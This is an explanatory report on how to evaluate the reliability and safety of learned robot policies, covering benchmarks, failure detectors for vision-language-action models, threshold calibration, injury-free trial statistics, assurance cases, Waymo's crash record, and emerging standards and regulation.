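| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 but completed 61 of its 100 attempts, so the score overstates how often it finished. The score also averages very different tasks, so it would mean very different things to a company that wants a robot to walk around a building and one that wants its laundry done. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

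A score also measures the whole system, including the software between the model and the motors. The independent evaluator Robocurve had GPT-6 Astra control real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. When Robocurve let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, with a median time of 4 minutes, and the average cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. A leaderboard would have ranked the same model far lower with the first controls than with the second.

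PhAIL, from the company Positronic Robotics, measures speed on a real arm. It launched in March with the task of moving items from one bin to another, and the company publishes a recording of every run (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Arkhangelskiy (2026), the company's founder, objects in *PhAIL* to the usual practice of counting successes within a time limit over at most 25 attempts. Two policies might each finish 80% of picks within a minute, and so have the same success rate, even though one typically takes 8 seconds and the other 40.

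PhAIL instead plots the share of attempts that have succeeded by each moment up to the time limit. It also calculates a "human-relative throughput", which compares the policy's speed with that of a person steering the same arm. A warehouse manager can easily interpret this figure, but it covers only picking from bins. In the first results, models from NVIDIA, Hugging Face and others were slower and less reliable than human operators.

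### The models that nobody outside has tested

Several of the best-known American models do not appear in these rankings. According to Understanding Robots, there is "almost no independent evaluation" of the top American robot models. Most American entries on RoboDojo come from Ai2 and NVIDIA, which release their models openly. The main exception is Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released in 2025. Almost all public information about Generalist's GEN-1.5, Dyna's DYNA-2 and Skild's S1 comes from the companies' own videos and blog posts.

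Companies can let others test a model without publishing it. On RoboArena, a developer keeps the policy on its own server, receives camera images from the evaluator's robot and sends back actions. A better excuse for staying off RoboArena is that it supports only one arm, and a policy built for another robot might do badly on that arm for reasons that would not matter to customers. An independent evaluator could avoid that problem by testing the company's own robot in rooms the company has not seen.

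Companies also choose their demonstrations, and skill at one task may not carry over to the next. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot beat the human record for 100 metres. The robots in that race ran into a barrier at the end instead of slowing down as a human runner would, and one caught fire.

### Registering predictions before deployment

None of the comparisons above was a forecast. RoboWorld's developers, for instance, compared their scores with a leaderboard snapshot from February 2026, five months before they published, so they could already see the results they were trying to match. They also judged the benefit of partial credit on the same eight policies that gave the headline result. Researchers in that position can unintentionally keep the choices that happen to fit the known results.

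A registered prediction would remove that possibility. Before robots start work at ten new sites, the simulator's developers would deposit three things with an independent body:

- A success rate for each policy at each site, with a 90% interval.
- A ranking of the policies, including several within five points of one another.
- A list of the kinds of failure they expect, with a rate for each.

The policies would stay unchanged during the test, and the evaluators would count every human intervention as a failure. With 1,000 tasks per policy at each site, they could measure a success rate near 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points, if the tasks were independent. Companies with robots already at work could collect this many results without staging any trials. Tedrake, who now also runs Walden Robotics, points out that robot companies gain experience from working in places such as factories,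 and that AI laboratories may lack this experience.

The intervals should contain the measured rates at about nine sites in ten. The policy ranked first in simulation should be the best, or within a percentage point or two of the best, at most sites. The simulator's predictions should also be more accurate than those from a cheap alternative, such as 100 real trials in the developer's own laboratory. If the ranking was correct but the predicted rates were 15 points off, developers could still use the simulator to choose between versions, but would need paired real trials to estimate how well the chosen one works. The list of failures would be the hardest part to get right. If most of the failures at the ten sites were of kinds that the developers had not listed, nobody should cite the simulator as evidence of safety, even if it had predicted every success rate.

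## Can a robot detect that it has left its training data?

No dataset covers every kitchen, and a simulator's developers cannot list every way a robot will fail. Both gaps would matter less if a robot could recognise trouble in time to stop or call for help. Agia (2026) argues in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that learned robots will need this kind of monitoring however large their training sets are.

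Engineers can look for situations unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection) or for attempts that are going wrong (failure detection). Many detectors treat an unfamiliar situation as a sign of failure, but robots often succeed in unfamiliar situations and fail in familiar ones.

### Unfamiliar scenes and failing attempts

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) tested OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on simulated tabletop tasks that they altered in seven ways, such as moving the camera, rewording the instruction or rearranging the objects. The robot succeeded in 751 of 1,400 attempts. It failed 27.5% of the time after a change of layout and 77.5% after a change of camera.

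They also trained a program to recognise altered scenes from the first camera image and the instruction. It recognised 1,184 of the 1,400 altered scenes. If the robot had refused to start in those 1,184, it would have avoided 604 failures but given up 580 successes. The other 45 failures happened in altered scenes that the program missed.

Robots also fail in scenes that look ordinary. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) ran three VLAs 500 times each on ten long LIBERO tasks, without adding any distribution shift. π0 failed in 18.6% of attempts, its variant π0-FAST in 38.6% and OpenVLA in 46.2%. *EqC* (2026) lists common causes, such as an object slipping, something blocking the camera's view, or small control errors building up. It judges a detector only by whether the attempt fails, because a needless takeover interrupts a robot that was coping.

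*RAFAIL* (2026) separately scores how unfamiliar each relationship in the scene is, such as the gripper's position relative to a cup, and estimates how much that relationship matters at the current stage of the task. It raises an alarm only when a relationship is both unfamiliar and important, so a strange vase at the back of the counter should not interrupt a grasp.

### Four detectors

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successes because it is difficult to collect every kind of failure. For example, a robot putting a square on a peg might drop it early, drop it late or leave it tilted. In the most consistent version of FAIL-Detect, a network learns to convert observations from successful attempts into random noise around zero. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from zero, and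 the detector uses the squared distance as the score.

The Toyota researchers tried several scores. The best one in each test averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the detector flags and the share of successes that it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 50%. Picking the best score after each test inflates these figures. Each detector also monitored a policy that performed a single task.

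A VLA often faces tasks it has never seen, so a detector that treats novelty as failure would raise frequent false alarms. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) instead detects failure from the numbers inside the VLA's final layer, just before it outputs an action. When plotted, these numbers fell in the same region for failed attempts at different tasks. A small network learns to recognise that region from both successful and failed attempts.

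The SAFE paper reports the ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50%. Across four simulated tests, one version of SAFE averaged 81.4% on tasks it was trained on and 78.0% on other tasks. The FAIL-Detect score, adapted for the paper to learn from failures too, fell from 79.7% to 71.0%.

VLA-FAIL, from Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, needs no failures and combines two checks:

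- The first measures how far the VLA's last-layer features lie from those of its fine-tuning data, relative to how widely those data spread in each direction.
- The second compares each new sequence of planned movements with the unused end of the previous one. Large, lasting disagreement suggests that the policy has no steady plan.

The alarm sounds if either check exceeds its threshold. The two checks together add only 1% to 2% to the time the VLA takes to choose its actions. On six real tasks with two VLAs, the area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. This figure combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures the detector catches, and 1 is perfect. VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that fails smoothly, for example by stopping calmly or ignoring the instruction. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on it alone near people.

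FailureSpot tries to find when a failure begins. During training, SAFE labels every moment of a failed attempt as failure, including the normal start. For FailureSpot, Ma and colleagues went through the recordings frame by frame and marked the moment when the robot first clearly departed from the task. To save labour, they first trained the detector on rough signs of trouble, such as commands for almost no motion or for wild swings. They then trained it on hand-marked recordings of only 15% of the attempts, choosing those where it was least certain.

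The detector was trained on three tasks and tested on seven new ones. The table gives its ROC-AUC for distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones, and for distinguishing failing moments from normal ones.

| Policy | Attempts, seen tasks | Attempts, unseen tasks | Moments, seen tasks | Moments, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 86.2% | 81.8% | 95.3% | 90.5% |
| π0-FAST | 90.8% | 82.6% | 81.2% | 85.8% |
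| OpenVLA | 50.6% | 50.3% | 74.5% | 63.0% |

With OpenVLA, the detector predicted which attempts would fail no better than guessing. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because OpenVLA plans one action at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare. At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot raised the alarm slightly before the average time marked as the start of failure. However, all these tests were in simulation. Seligmann and colleagues consider any single "point of failure" arbitrary when a robot can retry.

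Each group found that its own detector did best overall, so comparisons by other groups are more informative. On unseen LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA, SAFE scored 73.5% in its developers' test and 54.5% in the FailureSpot test. SAFE had trained on seven tasks in the first test and three in the second, which may explain much of the gap.

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a real arm. Its balanced accuracy fell from 99.2% on seen cube tasks to 79.7% on unseen ones, but rose from 78.4% on seen kitchen tasks to 87.8% on unseen ones. In simulation with OpenVLA, a distance measure similar to VLA-FAIL's first check fell from 67.0% on seen tasks to 51.3% on unseen ones. A detector's results on seen tasks are therefore a poor guide to its results on new ones.

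### Setting the threshold

To turn a score into an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using scores from past successful attempts. For example, an engineer who wants false alarms in at most 10% of successful attempts could record the highest score in each of 19 successful attempts and calculate the threshold from those 19 scores.

1. The engineer sorts the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
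2. A new successful attempt of the same kind brings the total to 20. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places.
3. The engineer sets the threshold at the 18th smallest score. The new attempt exceeds it only by taking place 19 or 20, which has a chance of 2 in 20, or 10%.

With *n* successes and a false-alarm target of *α*, the threshold is the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. A 10% target requires at least nine successes.

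The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over the sets of 19 successes that the engineer might have recorded. About one set in 20 would give a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 23%. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, and a program that assigned random scores would satisfy it. FAIL-Detect, SAFE and FailureSpot refine the method by letting the threshold vary during the attempt, because scores also rise and fall during successful attempts.

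The calculation in step 2 assumes that new attempts resemble the recorded ones closely enough for their scores to be interchangeable. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, and distribution shift violates it. Suppose the 19 scores were the numbers 1 to 19, so the threshold is 18 and any higher score sets off the alarm. In another kitchen, dimmer light adds 5 to every score without affecting how well the robot works. Attempts that would have scored 14 or more then set off the alarm, which raises the false-alarm rate to nearly a third.

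Xu and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this on their real robot. They set thresholds in familiar conditions, then crumpled the towel that the robot had to fold and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or changed the colour of the towel it used to wipe up a spill. In some tests, most scores flagged nearly every attempt, including successes. Thresholds based on successes in the new conditions worked better, but an engineer would have to collect successes in every new setting, where the robot may rarely succeed. The researchers add that some of the flagged successes were so slow or jerky that an alarm was perhaps justified.

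### Calibrating on altered scenes

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare the detector for shift. They add stray objects, change the background, reword the instruction, or combine such changes, and run the same VLA again. They use these runs to train a SAFE detector and set its thresholds. The real-robot tests contained stronger shifts, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

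The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Each figure is an average over nine false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%.

| Test | Always predicting failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

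SAFECAST beat SAFE in every row. But on the real robot with π0, a program that always predicted failure would have scored higher than either, because most attempts failed. SAFECAST also improved ROC-AUC on the real robot, from 0.26 to 0.38 with π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 with π0-FAST. The group's calculation gives 0 to a detector that always predicts failure, so these numbers are not comparable with the percentages above.

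The group set the thresholds from few examples. For the real robot, it had 23 successful calibration attempts with π0 and 31 with π0-FAST. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shift, and that detection may still get worse if the robot meets a change unlike the ones they made. SAFECAST therefore still depends on data coverage, but of the detector's data rather than the policy's.

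### False alarms and the clock

A detector checks the robot many times during an attempt, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues scored their failure predictor 60 actions into attempts of up to 220 actions. At that point it was warning of failure in 70.7% of the attempts that later failed and 12.5% of those that later succeeded. But it had already warned at least once in 83.5% of the failures and 50.7% of the successes. A robot that stopped at the first warning would have abandoned about half of the attempts that went on to succeed.

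The predictor's earlier warnings were also less reliable, with a ROC-AUC of 69% after 10 actions, 77% after 30 and 85% after 60. *PREFAIL* (2026), a paper on fast lifting and placing, similarly criticises out-of-distribution methods for declaring failure too early.

A detector that scores well on past failures may not give useful warnings. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) blocked part of the camera's view and trained a simple detector on OpenVLA's internal activity. In failed attempts, it separated the steps just before failure from the rest with an ROC-AUC of 97%. When the camera shook instead, the figure fell to 69%. The detector also averaged 3.3 warnings per attempt when nothing blocked the view.

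False alarms matter more as robots improve. If a robot does 200 tasks a day and fails at two, a detector with the detection and false-alarm rates Zhu and colleagues measured after 60 actions would catch one or two of these failures and raise about 25 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real.

A detector should also outperform a simple timer. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, failed attempts ran until the time limit. After 160 actions, all 649 failures but only 25 of the 751 successes were still running. A timer set to that point would have caught every failure, with false alarms in 3% of successes. A more elaborate detector is therefore useful mainly because it can raise the alarm earlier. Xu and colleagues found that an older detector, STAC, usually raised its alarm after a successful attempt would have finished.

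### After the alarm

A robot that behaves erratically may hit its surroundings, so it needs a fast alarm. Agia separates this kind of failure from stalled progress, in which the robot stands still or drifts and the alarm can usually come later. Agia's system, Sentinel, pairs a fast check on the consistency of planned actions with a vision-language model that watches video and judges progress. Together they detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tests of diffusion policies. The vision-language model could not protect a person from a sudden movement. Park and colleagues timed a vision-language monitor at 2.3 seconds per step, in which an arm moving at 10 cm per second travels 23 cm.

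After an alarm, the robot can slow down, retry, hand over to a person or stop. Even slowing down, which seems the mildest response, can cause problems, because a policy learns the timing of its demonstrations along with the movements. Seligmann and colleagues warn that extra delay can push a robot into unfamiliar states, and most policies in the LIBERO shift tests failed when the timing of commands changed. A developer would need to test the policy at the lower speed before relying on this response.

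Retrying works if the scene is still intact and the robot does something different. Ma and colleagues found that π0 often repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, so a retry should probably start from another position. Handing over to a person takes time because the person has to look at the scene and understand what went wrong. An operator who has dealt with 18 false alarms may not hurry to answer the next alarm. Stopping is not always safe. A safety filter can enforce its limits whether or not an alarm sounds, but it will not make the task succeed.

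All four responses take time, and contact tasks leave little of it. Some of FAIL-Detect's alarms came as the square slipped from the gripper or as two arms dropped a hammer during a handover. A glass that falls from a counter 90 cm high hits the floor in 0.43 seconds. An alarm at the moment of release can explain the breakage to the owner, but it comes too late for the robot to catch the glass. A useful warning comes earlier, when the fingers grip the rim badly. A camera may not show a poor grip, and Xu and colleagues suggest adding touch or sound. When a robot is folding a towel, an alarm after the mistake is still useful because the robot can start again.

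### Testing on other people's sites

In these experiments, the developers of each detector, or of a rival one, chose the tasks, the policies and the changes to the scene. Buyers need to know how a detector performs in places its developers did not choose. An independent evaluator could test this by picking 20 homes and workshops and revealing them only after the developer had fixed the policy, the detector and its thresholds.

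The detector would record its alarms without acting on them. If an alarm stopped the robot, nobody could tell whether the attempt would have succeeded. A supervisor would stand by to prevent harm, and the evaluator would count each intervention as a failure. People who could not see the alarms would watch video of each failure and mark the last moment when a response would have prevented it.

If the robot fails at 5% of tasks, 1,200 attempts would produce about 60 failures, enough to measure a detection rate near 80% to within about ten percentage points. With 60 attempts at each site, the evaluator could also estimate each site's false-alarm rate to within about eight points. The detector would have to beat both a timer and random alarms raised at the same rate.

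If the false-alarm rate stayed near its target at almost every site, that would show that thresholds can still work in unfamiliar places. If it did so only where the rooms resembled the developer's laboratory, each customer would need a calibration visit. Collecting nineteen successes at five minutes each takes about an hour and a half, but somebody would have to repeat the work for each task and probably after each update to the policy. If most correct alarms came too late to act on, the detector could help developers find out why the robot failed, but they could not rely on it to make up for missing data.

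## How much evidence is enough to let a learned robot work near people?

Even a good alarm misses some failures, so a hospital or a family still has to decide whether the missed failures are rare enough. Evaluators hope to see no injuries during testing, and they need to know how much an injury-free test proves.

If a robot completes *n* independent tasks without injuring anyone, we can say with 95% confidence that it injures someone in less than about 3/*n* of its tasks. If the robot's injury rate is *p*, the chance of no injuries in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

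After 300 trials without an injury, the robot might still injure somebody in 1 task out of 100. At 500 tasks a day, that would be five people a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without an injury. One injury during testing raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials, and two raise it to about 630,000.

The test also fails many robots that are safe enough. A robot that injures somebody once in 300,000 tasks on average is three times safer than the requirement, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 300,000 tasks without an injury. To have a 90% chance of passing, a robot would need to be about 28 times safer than the requirement.

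### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the robot's future work. If the 300 trials were 30 attempts in each of ten kitchens, and injuries depended entirely on the kitchen (for instance, on whether a toddler's chair stands where the arm swings out), the evaluator would have only ten independent observations. Even if no one were injured in any of the ten, about a quarter of all kitchens could still be dangerous. Real trials usually fall somewhere between full independence and full dependence on the location, and only testing in many places can show where.

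Conditions also change after the test. Grippers wear, grease collects on the cameras, and people who at first kept their distance start leaning across the robot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a clean record in the field may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck.

A software update reopens the question more abruptly. Retraining adjusts parameters that the network uses in many situations, so it can change behaviour the developer didn't intend to change. The earlier trials will then have tested a policy that no longer runs on the robot. A fleet of 100 robots doing 500 tasks each a day would complete 300,000 tasks in six days, but the new policy would be tested on customers during that time. A fleet of ten would need 60 days, so a company with ten robots that updated its policy every month would never complete 300,000 tasks on one version.

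The SparkLab group lists other changes that can undermine a safety claim, including new firmware, a recalibrated sensor, a different tool or payload, a network change and a new group of users. It recommends that developers analyse the impact of each change. A small change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the robot's body or core behaviour may need a new evaluation. The group warns against releasing an update just because it raises the average benchmark score.

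### Combining evidence in an assurance case

Few developers can run 300,000 trials for every version, so engineers in other safety-critical fields combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case. This is a structured argument that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. It starts from a precise claim, which names the robot, software version, tasks, place and level of supervision. It then breaks the claim into smaller ones that engineers can support separately. An invented case for a robot that clears tables in a staff canteen might run as follows:

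1. In 300 trials with people moving nearby, the policy never made a dangerous movement. It therefore makes one in at most about 1 in 100 such tasks.
2. The robot works mostly outside mealtimes, and site records show a person within its reach in 1 task out of 50.
3. Engineers drove the arm towards a dummy hand 3,000 times, and a separate safety filter stopped it every time. The filter therefore fails in at most about 1 case in 1,000.
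4. Multiplying the three gives at most one dangerous contact in 5 million tasks.

Showing the same rate directly would take 15 million trials without a failure, compared with 3,300 here. The two tested limits each hold with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. A formal proof could strengthen the third step by covering every speed and direction of approach, provided the sensors have located the hand correctly. Monitoring supports the second step, because staff can take the robot out of service if people start coming within reach more often.

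The multiplication is also the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that the filter fails independently of the policy. If low sun dazzles the cameras they share, the filter may fail exactly when the policy does. In the worst case, the third step contributes nothing, and the limit rises to one dangerous contact in 5,000 tasks. At 500 tasks a day, that is one every ten days instead of one every 27 years. The SparkLab group therefore warns against pooling evidence without checking for shared causes of failure. A filter with its own laser scanner and power supply would make the argument much more convincing.

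The first step has a similar problem. If the 300 trials had taken place in an empty canteen, they would be poor evidence of how the robot performs tasks with people nearby, because the presence of people may itself be a distribution shift.

An assurance case can also be wrong because it leaves out a hazard. The canteen argument covers contact with the arm but not a dropped knife or a wet floor. The team that writes the argument usually wants to sell the robot, so independent reviewers should check for missing hazards as well as errors in the arithmetic.

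### The record of driverless cars

Robotaxis are the closest precedent, because a company had to put a partly learned system among the public before anyone could count rare injuries. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, conducts a formal safety review before deployment and uses its crash record as a later check. It also expanded in stages, opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

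By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five areas without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

Three of the five areas had no serious-injury crashes, so the 3/*n* rule applies to them directly. For each of the three, the table gives the highest rate compatible with that record, in crashes per million miles.

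| Area | Driverless miles | Highest compatible rate | Rate for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are safer there, and Austin's is borderline. Atlanta's 8.6 million miles are too few to show much by themselves, because serious-injury crashes are rare and human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering that distance without one.

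The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate. Drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries. It also adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

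*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, their crash rate was 4% higher.

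Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to the human baseline because it includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that company dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. These objections matter for the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. But a pedestrian cares more about how the software compares with the cars and drivers actually on the road, and the evidence on that is good.

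Waymo's evidence still has gaps. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company has not driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

Almost any contact is a recognisable failure for a car, which should touch only the road, but a household robot touches things all day. The SparkLab group adds that robots must follow open-ended instructions and handle objects with unknown properties. A robotaxi can usually reduce its risk by pulling over, but a robot cannot always stop safely.

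Robots also lack the two numbers that made the Waymo comparison possible, a good measure of exposure and a human baseline. Miles are a reasonable measure of exposure for cars, but hours of operation are a poor one for robots, because 1,000 hours alone in a warehouse and 1,000 hours beside toddlers carry very different risks. Police reports give a baseline crash rate per mile for human drivers. The comparable baseline for a robot that unloads dishwashers would be the rate at which people injure somebody while doing that chore, and finding it would probably require a new survey.

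Robots are easier to make safe than cars in one respect. A car heavy enough to carry passengers can kill at ordinary city speeds, but engineers can build a light arm whose motors are too weak to cause serious injury by pushing. A physical limit of this kind is more convincing than any number of trials. However, a weak arm is less useful, since it can't lift a cast-iron pan, and the limit doesn't protect people from a knife in the gripper.

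### Six proposed levels of trustworthiness

In July 2026 the SparkLab group proposed a scale from T0 to T5 for the strength of safety claims. The group describes it as an analytical tool, not a certification scheme, and no standards body has adopted it.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0: none | No substantiated claim. Prototypes and selected demonstrations belong here. |
| T1: constrained | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within independent limits on speed, force and workspace, under constant human supervision. |
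| T2: partial | Selected skills, with monitoring and a planned response to known faults. A person must still be able to step in quickly. |
| T3: conditional | A complete task under validated conditions. The robot detects when it should no longer continue and recovers or asks for help in time. |
| T4: high | Several tasks within a validated setting. The robot handles foreseeable failures without an immediate human response. |
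| T5: sustained | A claim that stays justified while software, sites and tasks change, because each change triggers a review of the evidence. |

The group's example of T3 is a warehouse robot that picks and places specified kinds of objects in validated workspaces. The same robot would need new evidence to use a new tool or work in a public place. A claim cannot rank higher than its weakest safety-critical part, so a very capable general-purpose model with poor monitoring might stay at T1 or T2, while a simple industrial machine could reach T4. A robot can lose its level, for example after an unresolved incident or when monitoring stops working.

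The scale would help a buyer ask better questions. Under its description of T0, a polished video with no account of failures, resets or human help supports no safety claim. However, the levels contain no numbers. The group leaves it to future standards for each field to set acceptable injury rates and how much evidence is required, so two honest assessors could place the same robot at different levels. Companies might also advertise "T4" as if it were a certificate.

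### Standards and law in December 2026

Existing safety standards fit learned robots poorly. *Robotics* (2025), the International Organization for Standardization's current standard for industrial robots, excludes household robots and service robots in places open to the public. Other standards cover service robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most research focuses on physical safety and that the use of key standards in research lags behind the technology.

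Humanoids raise a further problem, because a two-legged robot can fall over when somebody cuts its power. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines that need active control to stay upright, on legs or wheels. It had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told a conference that the group developing it aims to publish around May 2028, ZDNet Korea reported. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not settle whether a humanoid is safe in a home.

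ISO also has a working group on humanoid robot datasets. In *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), who participate in the group, describe its first draft, which sets general requirements for recording the robot's body, its sensors, the task, the scene and the outcome together. They acknowledge that a large dataset may contain too many easy tasks and omit rare failures. A common format would make such gaps easier to find but would not fill them. It could also help accident investigators, who may need precise timing. When a person and a robot approach each other at a combined 2 metres per second, a timing error of 100 milliseconds changes the calculated distance between them by 20 cm, which may be enough to confuse a near miss with a collision.

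The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive, is due to apply from January 2027. It will require outside assessment for six categories of machinery. One of them, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function.

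The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A learned filter that detects people's hands would seem to qualify. A VLA that folds towels probably would not, if a conventional controller provides the protection. The regulation also leaves "self-evolving" undefined. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the term might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also those that finished training before sale. Most machine-learning systems in use finished training before sale, so the interpretation determines whether many products or few need the compulsory assessment.

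Software updates are another unresolved problem. Under the regulation, a "substantial modification" can be digital, but only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. It must also create a new hazard or increase a risk in a way that requires new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength. A planned monthly retraining would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, even if it changed how the robot behaves around people. Statistically, though, the count of clean trials would have to restart from zero after each retraining.

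Since 27 July 2026, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery belong in the Machinery Regulation instead of applying through the EU's AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) directs the European Commission to set further requirements through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that supplement a law.

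China has moved quickly on standards for humanoids. Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* reports that a committee under the industry ministry released a national standards system on 28 February 2026. It has six parts, including one on safety and ethics, and more than 120 institutions and companies helped develop it. In August the ministry published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028. The draft covers capability testing, grading, identification codes for individual robots and assessments of social impact, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Public comment closed on 23 September. Whether any of the standards sets a limit on injuries and specifies how to show that a robot meets it matters more than how many there are.

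### Reporting incidents with exposure

In June 2026 a humanoid robot kicked a child at a show. A person was reportedly controlling it remotely, so the incident is weak evidence about learned policies. It is more relevant to how close spectators may stand. Suppose a child runs towards a robot at 2 metres per second, the operator takes one second to react and the robot needs another half second to stop. The child covers 3 metres before the robot stops. If the robot's leg reaches 0.8 metres, the barrier should stand at least 3.8 metres away, whether a person or a learned policy controls the robot.

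ISO 25785-1 would probably not apply to such a show, because the draft excludes places open to the public and robots that travel only under an operator's control. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations but does not specify a distance.

A single kick cannot show how dangerous humanoids are, because nobody has published how many hours they spend near children. Researchers have the same problem with most robotaxi companies, because US firms must report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS researchers could not calculate crash rates for the others. They also had to discard about a quarter of the reports, which were duplicates or did not describe crashes on public roads, and then judge from written descriptions which of the remaining crashes a person would have reported to the police.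 *Rise of the machines*, the institute's paper on the study, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

The Machinery Regulation could also produce injury counts that can't be compared fairly. It requires member states to send the Commission information on accidents, defects and serious close calls every five years, but its list of required data does not include hours of use. Suppose one company reports four injuries in 2 million hours near people, and another reports one injury in 100,000 hours. The first company looks worse on injury counts alone, but its rate is 2 injuries per million hours, against 10 for the second. One injury in 100,000 hours is still compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 56 per million hours, so the second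 company would need a longer record before anyone could rank the two.

A useful register would require every operator to report the hours its robots spend within reach of people, by type of site and software version. Operators would report injuries, hard contacts, falls and near misses using fixed definitions, and state whether a policy or a person was in control. They would also count the times a human stepped in, because a dangerous robot can have few accidents if a supervisor keeps preventing them. An independent body would audit a sample of sites by checking their reports against the robots' logs.

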